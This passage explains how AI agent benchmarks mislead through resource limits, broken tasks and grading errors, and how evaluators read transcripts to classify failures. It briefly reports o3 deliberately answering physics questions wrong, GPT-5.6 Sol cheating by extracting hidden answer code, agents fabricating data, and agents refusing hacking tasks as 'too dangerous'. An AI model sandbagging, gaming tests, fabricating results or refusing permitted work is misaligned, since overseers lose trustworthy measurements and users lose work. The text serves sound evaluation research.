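This is a sensible compromise, but "within noise" means only that the experiment couldn't detect a difference. The measured difference was almost 2 points, and the top models on a leaderboard often differ by no more than that. Anthropic therefore advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

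### Failures that more time removes

Time limits can have larger effects than memory limits. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed runs had timed out under Terminal-Bench 2.1's standard time limits. The share ranged from 18% with Gemini CLI, Google's agent harness, to 68% with Claude Code, although the two harnesses ran different models.

They then gave some agents up to 32 times the standard time limit. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own agent harness. The extra time removed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower, not because it suited these models poorly.

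The longer runs also make the remaining failures more informative. At the largest time limit, few agents other than those built on small Qwen models still timed out, so agents must have failed most of the unsolved tasks for some other reason.

Anthropic made a similar change when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the standard limits, and 92.1% with four-hour limits and the task repairs then planned for version 2.1. As Anthropic argued, fixed time limits can hide an improvement in ability if the model's service is slow. But this result doesn't show how much the time limits mattered, because the repairs alone raised one agent's score by 12 points in the later comparison of versions 2.0 and 2.1.

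### Terminal-Bench's recalibration

The version 2.1 repairs included higher resource limits for tasks that a valid solution couldn't reliably finish. Buchanan and colleagues, who led this work, required limits of at least 1.5 times the time, memory and processing power that the reference solution and the grader needed. They changed only the time or memory limits on three tasks, which makes the effect of the change easier to isolate there.

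| Task | What changed | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| crack-7z-hash | Time and memory | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| gpt2-codegolf | Memory | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| torch-pipeline-parallelism | Memory | 8.3% | 10.0% |

These gains are small next to those from some repairs to the tests. The task polyglot-c-py went from 5% to 80% when only its tests changed. The 1.5 rule bases its minimum time limit on a script that already contains the solution. An agent also needs time to explore and make mistakes, so it can still run out of time under a limit that is long enough for the script.

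Version 3.0, released in July 2026 with 74 new tasks, had the same problem. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the benchmark's reviewers, agents failed some tasks because the budget was too small for the work. The team discovered this only when it looked at what agents had done across the whole benchmark.

Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method for version 4.0, released in August. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, and the Terminal-Bench team used the results to choose time, processor and memory settings that should not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

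The team also repaired 19 tasks whose instructions, environments or graders were unreliable or misspecified. It removed eight others: two that all the latest models solved every time, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still hit both the time limit and the token limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and the team had not turned on a setting that allows longer replies. Sonnet 5's 12.4% score on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* may therefore understate what it can do.

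Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost tied on version 3.0, at 33.8% and 34.4%, according to Terminal-Bench's report at the time. On version 4.0, Claude Fable 5 scored 44.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%. The new limits may have contributed to this gap, but so may the repaired and removed tasks.

### Running the reference solution under the agent's limits

A reference solution that passes on an idle machine with plenty of memory says little about whether the task can be solved under the conditions of the evaluation. A better control has four steps:

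1. Run the reference solution and the grader in the agent's container, with the same time, memory, processor and network limits.
2. Run as many copies at once as there will be agents, and run them back to back.
3. Record the peak memory and total time, and raise any limit that leaves too little slack.
4. Repeat the control whenever the machines, the limits or the level of parallel work change.

Snorkel AI reports that running Terminal-Bench's reference solutions and graders in parallel and back to back exposed failures that a single clean run would not have shown. Such runs can catch faults like the load-sensitive test in GameEngineBench, which rejected a correct solution on two first attempts.

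This control is weaker on bug-fixing benchmarks because applying a finished patch takes almost no resources. Nguyen's final container had two processor cores, 10 GiB of memory and no network connection, and the reference patch mainly shows that the grader can run within those limits. An agent may need more memory to install packages or run the project's tests. The evaluator can check whether the limits caused failures by rerunning a sample of failed tasks with much looser ones, as Buchanan and colleagues did with time limits.

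Reference solutions don't test the model service, so evaluators also need to record why each run ended. *BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark on the analysis of brain recordings, has a written rule for this. Evaluators rerun a task with the same settings if the model's provider times out or a container fails to start, and they don't count the interruption against the model. They count crashes in the model's code as failures and don't rerun those tasks.

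A memory crash in the middle of a run is hard to classify as either a harness failure or a model failure. Rerunning every such crash until it produces a verdict gives extra attempts to agents that use memory carelessly, but counting every crash as a failure blames some agents for a spike they couldn't have foreseen. It seems best to report these crashes separately and rerun them once with a higher memory limit, which would show whether memory was the only obstacle.

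Software can automate much of this. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can retry runs that end in an error. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that it can also fail a whole evaluation if, for example, more than 10% of runs have errors, which resembles the CDC's rule for discarding a batch of coronavirus tests. Epoch AI normally clears all errors before publishing a score on its own site, except in extreme cases. Nguyen's rule for accepting a change to an agent requires, among other things, that infrastructure errors don't rise.

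Readers also need to know how many runs were excluded, because either counting or removing them can distort pass rates. Before studying why runs failed, Buchanan and colleagues removed infrastructure errors, which made up about 27% of the original runs. Counting those errors as failures would have cut every agent's pass rate by roughly a quarter if they were spread evenly. If they were concentrated on long or demanding tasks, removing them could make the agents look too good.

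### When a time limit is part of the task

In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that would have topped the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. It had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks allowed only five. This lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on three and left two unchanged. The organisers accepted that the company had acted in good faith but withheld the score, comparing the agent to a student who gets extra time in an exam (Terminal-Bench, *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts*, 2025). A day later, the agent took first place with the correct limits.

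The organisers were right to require the same limits for everyone, but a model, unlike a student in an exam, can slow down when its service is busy. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its model service, although it hasn't measured this formally. On a benchmark of reasoning about rules, *DAR* (2026) reports that open models timed out in 10.6% of runs, typically while they were still writing or calling tools, while closed models had almost no errors. *DAR* attributes the timeouts much more to the models' response times than to their ability.

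One remedy is to exclude waiting time from the limit. Inspect's "working limit" excludes time spent waiting for a connection to the model and retrying after a rate-limit error, according to UK AISI's *Setting limits*. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, an older version of the documentation, notes that Inspect couldn't separate retries from real work for some providers. A working limit still counts the time a slow service takes to write a successful reply.

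Evaluators could limit tokens instead of time, since server speed doesn't affect the token count. That would be fairer to a model on slow hardware, but it would penalise a model like Sonnet 5 that writes a lot, even if it writes quickly. That penalty is appropriate only if the evaluator wants to measure efficiency.

A strict time limit is appropriate when speed is part of the job, as it is when restoring a service that customers are using. The evaluator should then test the complete system that would do the work, including its model service, and tell the agent how long it has. Terminal-Bench has done this since version 3.0. An agent that doesn't know the limit can't choose a faster method or save a usable partial result before time runs out.

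A five-minute limit set only to save money is a poor test of whether a model can do the work at all, because a timeout shows only that this agent didn't finish in five minutes on that service. An eight-hour limit is much better for this purpose, although a run that long can be expensive, and an agent that needs all eight hours may be of little use to someone who wants an answer the same morning.

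## Sorting failures by reading transcripts

Software can count timeouts and crashes because they usually leave an error message. A vague instruction or a tool that does nothing leaves none, so an evaluator may notice it only by reading the transcript.

### What a transcript adds to a score

If a strong model scores 0 on hello-world, the transcript shows whether the model wrote the file to the wrong directory or the harness ignored a valid command. It shows whether the test program crashed only if the harness also saved the grader's output. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends storing the grader's input, criteria and decision with the rest of the record.

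Some faults are obvious to anyone who reads the transcript. Shi and colleagues describe a run of a GAIA2 task in which the task's events never occurred. Claude Code kept working for 270 steps over 36 hours and received only empty notification lists. On MMAU, an audio-understanding benchmark, the adapter discarded the recordings, so agents had to judge a speaker's emotion from the written words.

A transcript can also show that a model underperformed on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong because it expected a penalty for doing too well. The score alone would have suggested that o3 didn't know the physics.

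### From a failed run to a cause

Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators should read every failure and explain each one in writing. If there are too many to read, a random sample can show roughly how common each cause is, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 30 randomly chosen failures all look fair, up to about 12% of the rest could still be unfair.

A targeted sample finds faults faster than a random one. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading runs that hit a limit or a tool error, tasks whose results vary a lot between attempts, and easy tasks failed by a model that solved harder ones. It also suggests reading some passing runs, especially suspiciously short ones. A targeted sample can't show how common a fault is, because it contains a higher share of suspicious runs than the full set.

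A failed run often contains several errors, and the last one is the easiest to see. Suppose an agent can't download a dataset, makes up plausible numbers and submits a report that the grader rejects. The made-up numbers caused the rejection, but the run had already gone wrong at the download. Someone reading the transcript should look for the earliest decisive fault, the first event that would probably have led to a pass if it had gone differently. They should still record the fabrication, because it is a good reason not to trust the agent with real work.

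Dubois and colleagues suggest asking a language model where the run departed from a known solution. This gives the reader a place to start in the transcript, although the agent may have taken another valid route.

The reader then labels the fault. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for diagnosing agents' failures. Each label records the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it happened, the condition that triggered it, and the action that would have corrected it. This detail is useful because broad labels hide differences in cause. A report may be missing because the computation was too hard, or because the agent finished it and forgot to save the file. When Huang and colleagues sorted 961 failures into eight broad categories, 264 fell under "incomplete", and these came from 163 groups with different causes.

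A second reader should label the same transcript without seeing the first reader's label. Dubois and colleagues add that readers ideally shouldn't know what result the researchers expect. Huang and colleagues also hid the model's name from the people who checked their labels.

Even if both readers agree, the label is only a hypothesis until someone fixes the suspected fault and reruns the agent. Kirgis and colleagues report that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. But one successful rerun is weak evidence. An agent that passes 30% of the time without the fix has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least one of three reruns, so the evaluator needs several runs with the fix and several without it.

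If the suspected cause is a habit of the agent, there may be nothing to repair. Huang and colleagues instead create new tasks that contain the same trigger in a different setting and check whether the agent makes the same mistake. They tested 94 explanations on at least three new tasks each. For 20 explanations, the mistake recurred on at least two thirds of the new tasks. For 26 it recurred on a smaller share, and for 48 it did not recur at all. Those 48 may still be right about the original runs, since some difficulties are specific to one task. But these results suggest that a convincing explanation of one transcript is a poor basis for a general claim about a model.

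### METR's spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

Much of the vocabulary for labelling failures comes from METR's 2024 guidelines. METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after moderate further work, for example if someone stole it and fine-tuned it. The guidelines therefore sort failures by how easily someone could remove the cause.

| Category | Meaning | Example | What the evaluator should do |
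|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Unrelated to underlying ability, with an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks | The agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left | Fix the cause and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real failure | No obvious fix, and more work might not help | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to improve the agent on practice tasks, then let the remaining failures on test tasks stand |
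| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task could do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on practice tasks and then let the remaining failures stand |

METR always counts bugs as spurious, and lists three kinds:

- *Agent bugs* are faults in the agent harness. It may cut off the task description, describe a tool's syntax wrongly, supply broken tools or crash.
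- *Task bugs* include incorrect scoring, a crashed environment, a missing file, an ambiguous instruction and obstacles that human testers didn't face.
- *Infrastructure bugs* include crashed runs, incorrect time or token limits, long waits for a busy model, and security restrictions tighter than the evaluator intended.

METR counts a browsing tool's failure to display a particular website as a tradeoff rather than a bug, because adding special code for every such site would tune the agent to the test.

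This gives evaluators a lot of discretion, so METR proposed safeguards. A third party can check that every failed run has an explanation and a defensible category. If the score falls after the evaluators exclude or rerun "spurious" failures, METR treats this as a sign that they are gaming the test. METR also wanted evaluators to try the whole procedure on a reference model first. It called its guidelines informed guesses and acknowledged that it had not confirmed by experiment that the categories were natural groups or behaved as it expected.

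The evidence on how METR has applied the scheme since then is patchy. *Implications of GPT-5 Benchmark Saturation*, a blog post by the company Sparkco, reports that METR judged about 25–35% of GPT-5's failures in 2025 to be spurious. The figure is second-hand, but other evidence also points to faults in METR's tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that made METR underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In a January 2026 revision, METR changed or removed many tasks and moved from its own evaluation software to Inspect.

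METR also checks whether its overall results are plausible. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 2 hours and 42 minutes. The estimate broadly matched METR's impressions of the model and the model's results on hand-scored tasks.

By June 2026, labels had a much larger effect. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, but would have given the model credit for work it didn't do. Still, a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so these failures are weak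 evidence that it lacked the ability.

### Refusals, giving up and formatting slips

METR classes an ethical refusal as a spurious failure because a little fine-tuning would probably remove it. Shi and colleagues reran runs that failed because of service outages, rate limits or broken containers, but not refusals, which they considered part of the model's behaviour. Both choices suit their purposes, since METR wanted to know what a model could do if someone modified it, and Shi and colleagues were comparing models as their developers offer them. Either way, evaluators should report refusals separately, because a model that refuses ten hacking tasks is very different from one that tries them all and fails.

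METR considers a failure spurious if the agent gives up with plenty of budget left. It treats dropping one approach too quickly as a tradeoff, since a more persistent agent may waste its budget on approaches that don't work. An agent may also stop because it has run out of ideas, which is closer to a real failure. Shi and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often with Terminus-2 than with Codex, so the harness seems to matter too. To test whether stopping early caused a failure, an evaluator can tell the agent how much budget remains and ask it to continue. If it still fails, stopping early probably wasn't the main problem.

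METR's list of spurious failures also includes failing to follow simple formatting, but the reader should first check whether the instruction specified the format. On AA-LCR, a benchmark of questions about long documents, Shi and colleagues found a task that accepted "0.304" and rejected "30.4 percentage points". This is a task bug, because the instruction didn't specify which to use. If the instruction clearly specifies a format and the agent ignores it, the mistake is the agent's and could cause trouble for a customer.

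For bad habits in general, METR suggests checking whether an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake always goes in the same direction. For example, training could probably correct a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are. If a model sometimes underestimates difficulty and sometimes overestimates it, METR counts the resulting failures as real.

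### Searching thousands of transcripts

People can't read every transcript in a large evaluation, so evaluators use scanners, programs that search transcripts for a pattern. Some look for fixed phrases, and others ask a language model to apply written definitions. The paper by Dubois and colleagues is joint work by the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, METR and others. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the paper draws on practices from several evaluators' projects, and its examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK institute built with Meridian Labs.

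The paper's seven steps are to decide the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question to something observable, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. Its main example began with a surprisingly low score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that called necessary steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

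They first searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but models refuse in many ways, and the search missed clear refusals. So they had a language model sort the transcripts into no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. In early tests, the model sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to clarify its task.

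To validate a scanner, Dubois and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Run it on the transcripts.
2. Choose a sample that covers passes and failures, every category, and cases where the scanner was unsure. Include transcripts it didn't flag, since otherwise nobody will notice what it misses.
3. Have people label the sample without seeing the scanner's answers. One careful person is enough for plain facts, but matters of judgement need several.
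4. Compare the labels, and validate again if the scanner's model changes.

On 400 labelled samples, the refusal scanner chose the correct category out of four 99% of the time, but one researcher did the labelling, and refusals are easier to recognise than most causes of failure. The researchers also changed a definition after looking at the results, then retested the scanner on the same validation set instead of a new one.

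The changed definition counts an agent as refusing indirectly if it abandons a task and claims that the task is unsolvable, but sometimes the claim is true. For example, an agent would be right to report that OSWorld's virtual machine had no battery. Before accepting this label, an evaluator should check the environment or run the reference solution.

### How common each cause is

Huang and colleagues classified 940 failures and attributed 95.0% to the agents' work on the task, 3.1% to the harness and 1.9% to formatting. They also checked nine environments that every tested agent had failed, and all nine accepted their reference solutions.

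These low figures come from unusually well-checked tasks. The system made 1,451 attempts to build new tasks from existing benchmarks. In 349 of them, the reference solution failed or an agent that did nothing passed. A reviewing agent then rejected another 638 that had passed both controls. The problem it found most often was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work, but in 255 attempts it found that the grader required something the instruction hadn't mentioned. Benchmarks without such a review probably have more unfair failures.

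People checked a random sample of 20 surviving tasks and found that six had either a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. This suggests that the classification missed some unfair failures, though it doesn't necessarily contradict the 1.9%, because an agent may guess the right format or fail for another reason first. The harness may also matter more than the 3.1% suggests, since Claude Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of its runs with Terminus-2, compared with 12–13% with three other harnesses.

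Shi and colleagues studied a much larger and less filtered set of failures, from hard tasks in 45 benchmarks. Two human panels independently labelled 200 runs (182 in the paper's appendix). Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled 6,028 runs (5,898 in the appendix) by three leading models, each with two harnesses. The table gives the range across the six combinations.

| Label | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
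| Wrong factual answer | 23–27% |
| Bug in the agent's code | 15–23% |
| Passed the supplied tests but failed hidden ones | 5–10% |
| Blocked by the environment | 3–9% |
| Delivered nothing | 1–7% |
| Syntax error | about 1% |
| Six less reliable labels combined | 17–24% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that gaps in the models' capabilities are the main cause of failure, because the first three labels are common with every model and harness. But Gemini had no label for a broken task. The researchers had included one for graders that enforce unstated requirements, but dropped it because the two panels didn't agree well enough on when to apply it. Some unfair failures may be among the unlabeled ones, which made up at least 14% of the runs for every combination of model and harness. Others probably ended up under the labels for wrong answers and bugs.

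Other results in the same paper suggest this matters. Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest candidate tasks for their benchmark, Harbor-Index. The reviewers rejected about a third as broken, even though a language model had already screened out many suspect tasks. On several AA-LCR tasks, all 16 combinations of model and harness gave the same answer, and the reviewers found that it was right and the reference answer was wrong. A model comparing those answers with the reference would probably have labeled them "wrong factual answer".

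The audit is better evidence about the harness. The environment blocked GPT-5.4 in 9.3% of its failed runs with Terminus-2 and 3.5% of those with Codex. Shi and colleagues also conclude from reading transcripts that Terminus-2 makes it harder for agents to check and correct their work.

### How far readers agree

In the study by Shi and colleagues, the two panels agreed with each other at κ = 0.66, and Gemini agreed with their combined labels at κ = 0.51. The researchers had adjusted the definitions over 14 rounds to match those same labels, so Gemini might do worse on new runs. Small changes in wording could also have large effects. Gemini agreed fairly well with people on timeouts when given a short definition (κ = 0.48), but it stopped using the label when given a longer definition with an instruction to prioritize timeouts.

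Readers also disagree about which tasks are broken. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and judged 25 of them flawed: nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one, the seat-upgrade tool changed only the price. They later discovered that a team at Amazon had done a similar review and flagged 24 tasks. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (κ = 0.64).

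Removing the 25 flawed tasks roughly doubled the average share of tasks that agents passed on all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues interpret this as hidden ability, but the increase alone doesn't show that. On average, the agents consistently passed about 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25, so they had almost never consistently passed the removed tasks. Removing 25 very hard but fair tasks would have had the same effect. The evidence for hidden ability is the faults that people found in the tasks, and rerunning the agents on repaired versions would directly test whether they have that ability.

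Knowing the score can influence a reader too. Someone who knows that a run failed will look for a mistake, and long transcripts nearly always contain one. Kirgis and colleagues write that they didn't show their judging models the result, but the instructions in their appendix begin with a check of whether the benchmark marked the run as a failure. It would be safer for the reader to judge the work before seeing the verdict, and then use the grader's output to explain any disagreement.

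Some disagreements can't be settled from the transcript because it lacks the evidence. An agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct everything the agent saw. In the computer-use audit, judging models found fewer false rejections without screenshots. Automated review can also fail on very long transcripts. Gemini returned no usable labels for 1.6% of the runs Shi and colleagues gave it, mostly because the transcripts were too long.

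### Whether to read transcripts routinely

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should analyse transcripts for every major benchmark and model release, and give independent reviewers access where the logs are too sensitive to publish. They argue that even better benchmarks would still need this analysis, because designers can't foresee everything an agent will do. This argument is most convincing for shortcuts and cheating, but it also applies to unfair failures, since nobody can list every valid solution to an open-ended task in advance.

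They also consider the objection that judging models can have the same problems as the evaluations they check. They answer that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few transcripts closely is more informative than paying for more runs. This seems right for a fault like GAIA2's, which one transcript is enough to expose.

Their own results give less support for leaving the work to models. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the τ-bench tasks, including 12 that people considered sound, and missed two of the 25 flawed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 and missed one. If people had read only the flagged tasks, they would have skipped just 15 or 17 of the 50. The comparison may also overstate the models' accuracy, because Kirgis and colleagues had the models' answers before they made their own final check.

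## What grading errors do to a score

A benchmark score is an average over hundreds of runs, and grading errors can raise it, lower it or cancel out. If evaluators know how often each kind of error happens, they can calculate its effect on the score and sometimes correct for it.

### From solve rate to score

The calculation needs five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b* | Share of tasks that are broken |
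| *p* | True solve rate on the other, sound tasks |
| *s* | Chance that correct work passes |
| *c* | Chance that wrong work fails |
| *q* | Pass rate on broken tasks |

A run on a sound task can pass in two ways. The agent solves the task and the grader accepts the solution, which has probability *ps*, or the agent gets it wrong and the grader accepts it anyway, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). Sound tasks make up 1 − *b* of the benchmark, and broken tasks contribute *bq*. The expected score is therefore

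*r* = (1 − *b*)[*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)] + *bq*.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse the same formula for the case with no broken tasks. In their example, a judging model passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. With this judge, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. The score matches the true rate only when that rate is 75%. The general formula for this rate is (1 − *c*) / [(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)].

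The same grader can overstate a weak model's score by accepting some of its many wrong submissions, and understate a strong model's score by rejecting some of its many correct ones. Broken tasks that no model passes lower both scores, but they lower the stronger model's by more points.

### Working backwards

Solving the formula for *p* gives

*p* = [(*r* − *bq*)/(1 − *b*) − (1 − *c*)] / (*s* + *c* − 1).

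The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that passes correct and wrong work equally often. Because the formula divides by J, any error in the numerator grows as J shrinks. An error of 2 points becomes 2.2 points when J is 0.9, and 10 points when J is 0.2. The formula can even give a solve rate below zero, which would mean at least one input is wrong.

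The inputs usually come from a small set of runs that people have labelled. If evaluators estimate the error rates of Lee and colleagues' example judge from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 9 points either way around a true rate of 50%, even with unlimited test questions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the two sides of a comparison separately, and the difference between them fell from 11.3 points to 3.2. The interval around the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so it didn't show which side was higher.

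### When the order of two models changes

If two models attempt the same tasks and the grader's error rates are the same for both, grading errors shrink the gap between their scores but don't reverse it, except by chance. Their order can change when the grader makes more errors on one model than on the other. In this invented example, 10% of tasks are broken and neither model passes them. Model A is better, but it often solves tasks in ways the tests' author didn't foresee.

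| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True solve rate on sound tasks | 60% | 55% |
| Chance that correct work passes | 80% | 95% |
| Chance that wrong work fails | 95% | 95% |
| Reported score | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Model B has a false lead of 4 points on the reported scores. Correcting both models' scores with the same average error rates widens that lead to 5.5 points. Only correcting each model's score with its own error rates recovers the true scores.

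Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which two small models answered biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judging model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates gave an interval too wide to rank the models, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because the judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

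A method that relies more on the human labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing error rates across models, and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between them. That seems right for agents too, since two agents can easily differ in how conventional their solutions are.

### SWE-bench Verified and the 83.6% ceiling

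OpenAI's audit identified 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16.4% of the 500. The model with the best score at the time, 80.9%, failed about 95 tasks. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, they made up about 86% of its failures.

The same 82 tasks would have mattered much less to an earlier model.

| Score | Tasks failed | Largest share that the 82 faulty tasks can explain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 300 | 27% |
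| 60% | 200 | 41% |
| 80.9% | about 95 | 86% |

Broken tasks account for *b*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*) of all failures. As models improve, 1 − *r* shrinks, while the number of broken tasks stays the same. The same benchmark can therefore be a decent guide to what weak models can't do but a poor one for strong models.

The 86% is an upper limit, because the model may have passed some faulty tasks and failed more of the sound ones.

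The faulty 16.4% of tasks would cap scores at 83.6% only if *q* were zero, but GPT-5.2 had already passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). That is about 469 tasks, so even if it passed all 418 of the other tasks, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones, or more than 60%.

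A model that scores above the ceiling calculated from an audit may have remembered or guessed what the tests required, or the auditors may have called some fair tasks faulty. The score alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. It does show that the ceiling isn't a strict limit, and that any points above it come from tasks the auditors distrusted.

### What zero passes in ten runs implies

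Suppose a model fails the same task ten times. Suppose also that 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and never pass, and that the model passes each of the others 30% of the time. A sound task produces ten failures with probability 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.8%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this task is broken is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028) ≈ 65%.

That is a large rise from 5%, but the calculation leaves out tasks that are sound and simply too hard. If a further 10% of tasks are beyond the model, 85% remain at the 30% pass rate, and the probability becomes

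0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.028) ≈ 29%.

The task is now twice as likely to be too hard as to be broken.

Anthropic advises that when a frontier model never passes a task over many runs, such as 100, the task is most often broken. More runs help less than one might expect.

| Assumptions | Broken, after 0 of 10 | Broken, after 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% broken, all others pass 30% of the time | 65% | almost 100% |
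| 5% broken, 10% beyond the model | 29% | 33% |
| The same, after controls remove four in five broken tasks | 7% | 9% |

Repeated runs rule out bad luck, but they can't distinguish a broken task from one beyond the model, because both fail every time. After enough runs, the probability that a consistently failed task is broken depends only on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. Anthropic's advice is therefore correct when broken tasks outnumber those the model can't do. This is plausible for a strong model on a benchmark of routine work that nobody has checked carefully. The advice is probably wrong for a benchmark that was designed to be very hard or has already been checked with good controls. For example, every agent that Huang and colleagues tested failed in nine environments, all of which accepted their reference solutions.

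Even then, the advice is useful as a reason to check for a fault. Anthropic itself treats zero passes as a sign to double-check the task and its grader, and a 29% chance of a fault easily justifies spending a few minutes reading a transcript.

Real tasks can also have pass rates between zero and 30%. A task that the model solves 2% of the time will produce ten straight failures 82% of the time, and a hundred straight failures 13% of the time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) gives exact 95% limits on the true rate of an event that was never observed. It counts runs in which an agent does damage, but the same arithmetic applies to passes. Zero events in 8 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 36.9%, and zero in 16 with a rate as high as 20.6%. Ten straight failures are compatible with a pass rate as high as 30.8%, and a hundred with a rate as high as 3.6%.

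The assumptions that broken tasks never pass and that runs are independent can both fail. Broken tasks sometimes pass, as SWE-bench Verified shows. If a broken task passes 10% of its runs, the 65% in the first calculation falls to 39%, because such a task would often have passed at least once in ten runs. If all ten runs were on a machine that was short of memory, they give little more evidence than one run.

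### Audits that look only at failures

Evaluators who suspect unfair grading naturally start with the failures. If they change only those verdicts, the score can't go down.

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 sound tasks. The grader rejects 5 of the correct solutions and accepts 5 of the wrong ones, so the errors cancel and the score is still 50%. Auditors then review only the failures, find the 5 false rejections, and raise the score to 55%. Each correction is justified, but the new score is less accurate because the 5 false acceptances still count. Deleting broken tasks only when a model has failed them also inflates the score, since lucky passes on other broken tasks stay in the total.

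An audit that covers only passes has the opposite bias. *SWE-ABS*, for example, applied strengthened tests to patches that had already passed, so it could only lower scores.

The remedy is to sample both. If *x* is the share of audited passes that were wrong, and *y* is the share of audited failures that deserved to pass, the corrected score is

*r*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *r*)*y*.

For example, an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks. Reviewers check 50 random passes and find 4 that should have failed, then check 50 random failures and find 10 that should have passed. The corrected score is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 77.6%. Auditing only the failures would have given 84%. This formula doesn't divide by J, so it stays stable when the grader is poor, but reviewers have to audit a new sample for every model.

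The margin of error in this example is about 6 points either way. Most of it comes from the passes, because there are four times as many passes as failures. For a high-scoring agent, reviewers would do better to spend most of their time on passes, although few audits do this.

Reviewers should see passes and failures mixed together, without the grader's verdict or the model's name. A few labels can change a result. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, changing 7 of 600 labels would have erased one of the differences it reports.

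Before seeing how their rules affect the scores, evaluators should also write down what makes a task broken, which alternative answers are acceptable and when to repeat a run. An evaluator who decides these case by case can keep finding faults until the score looks right, possibly without noticing.

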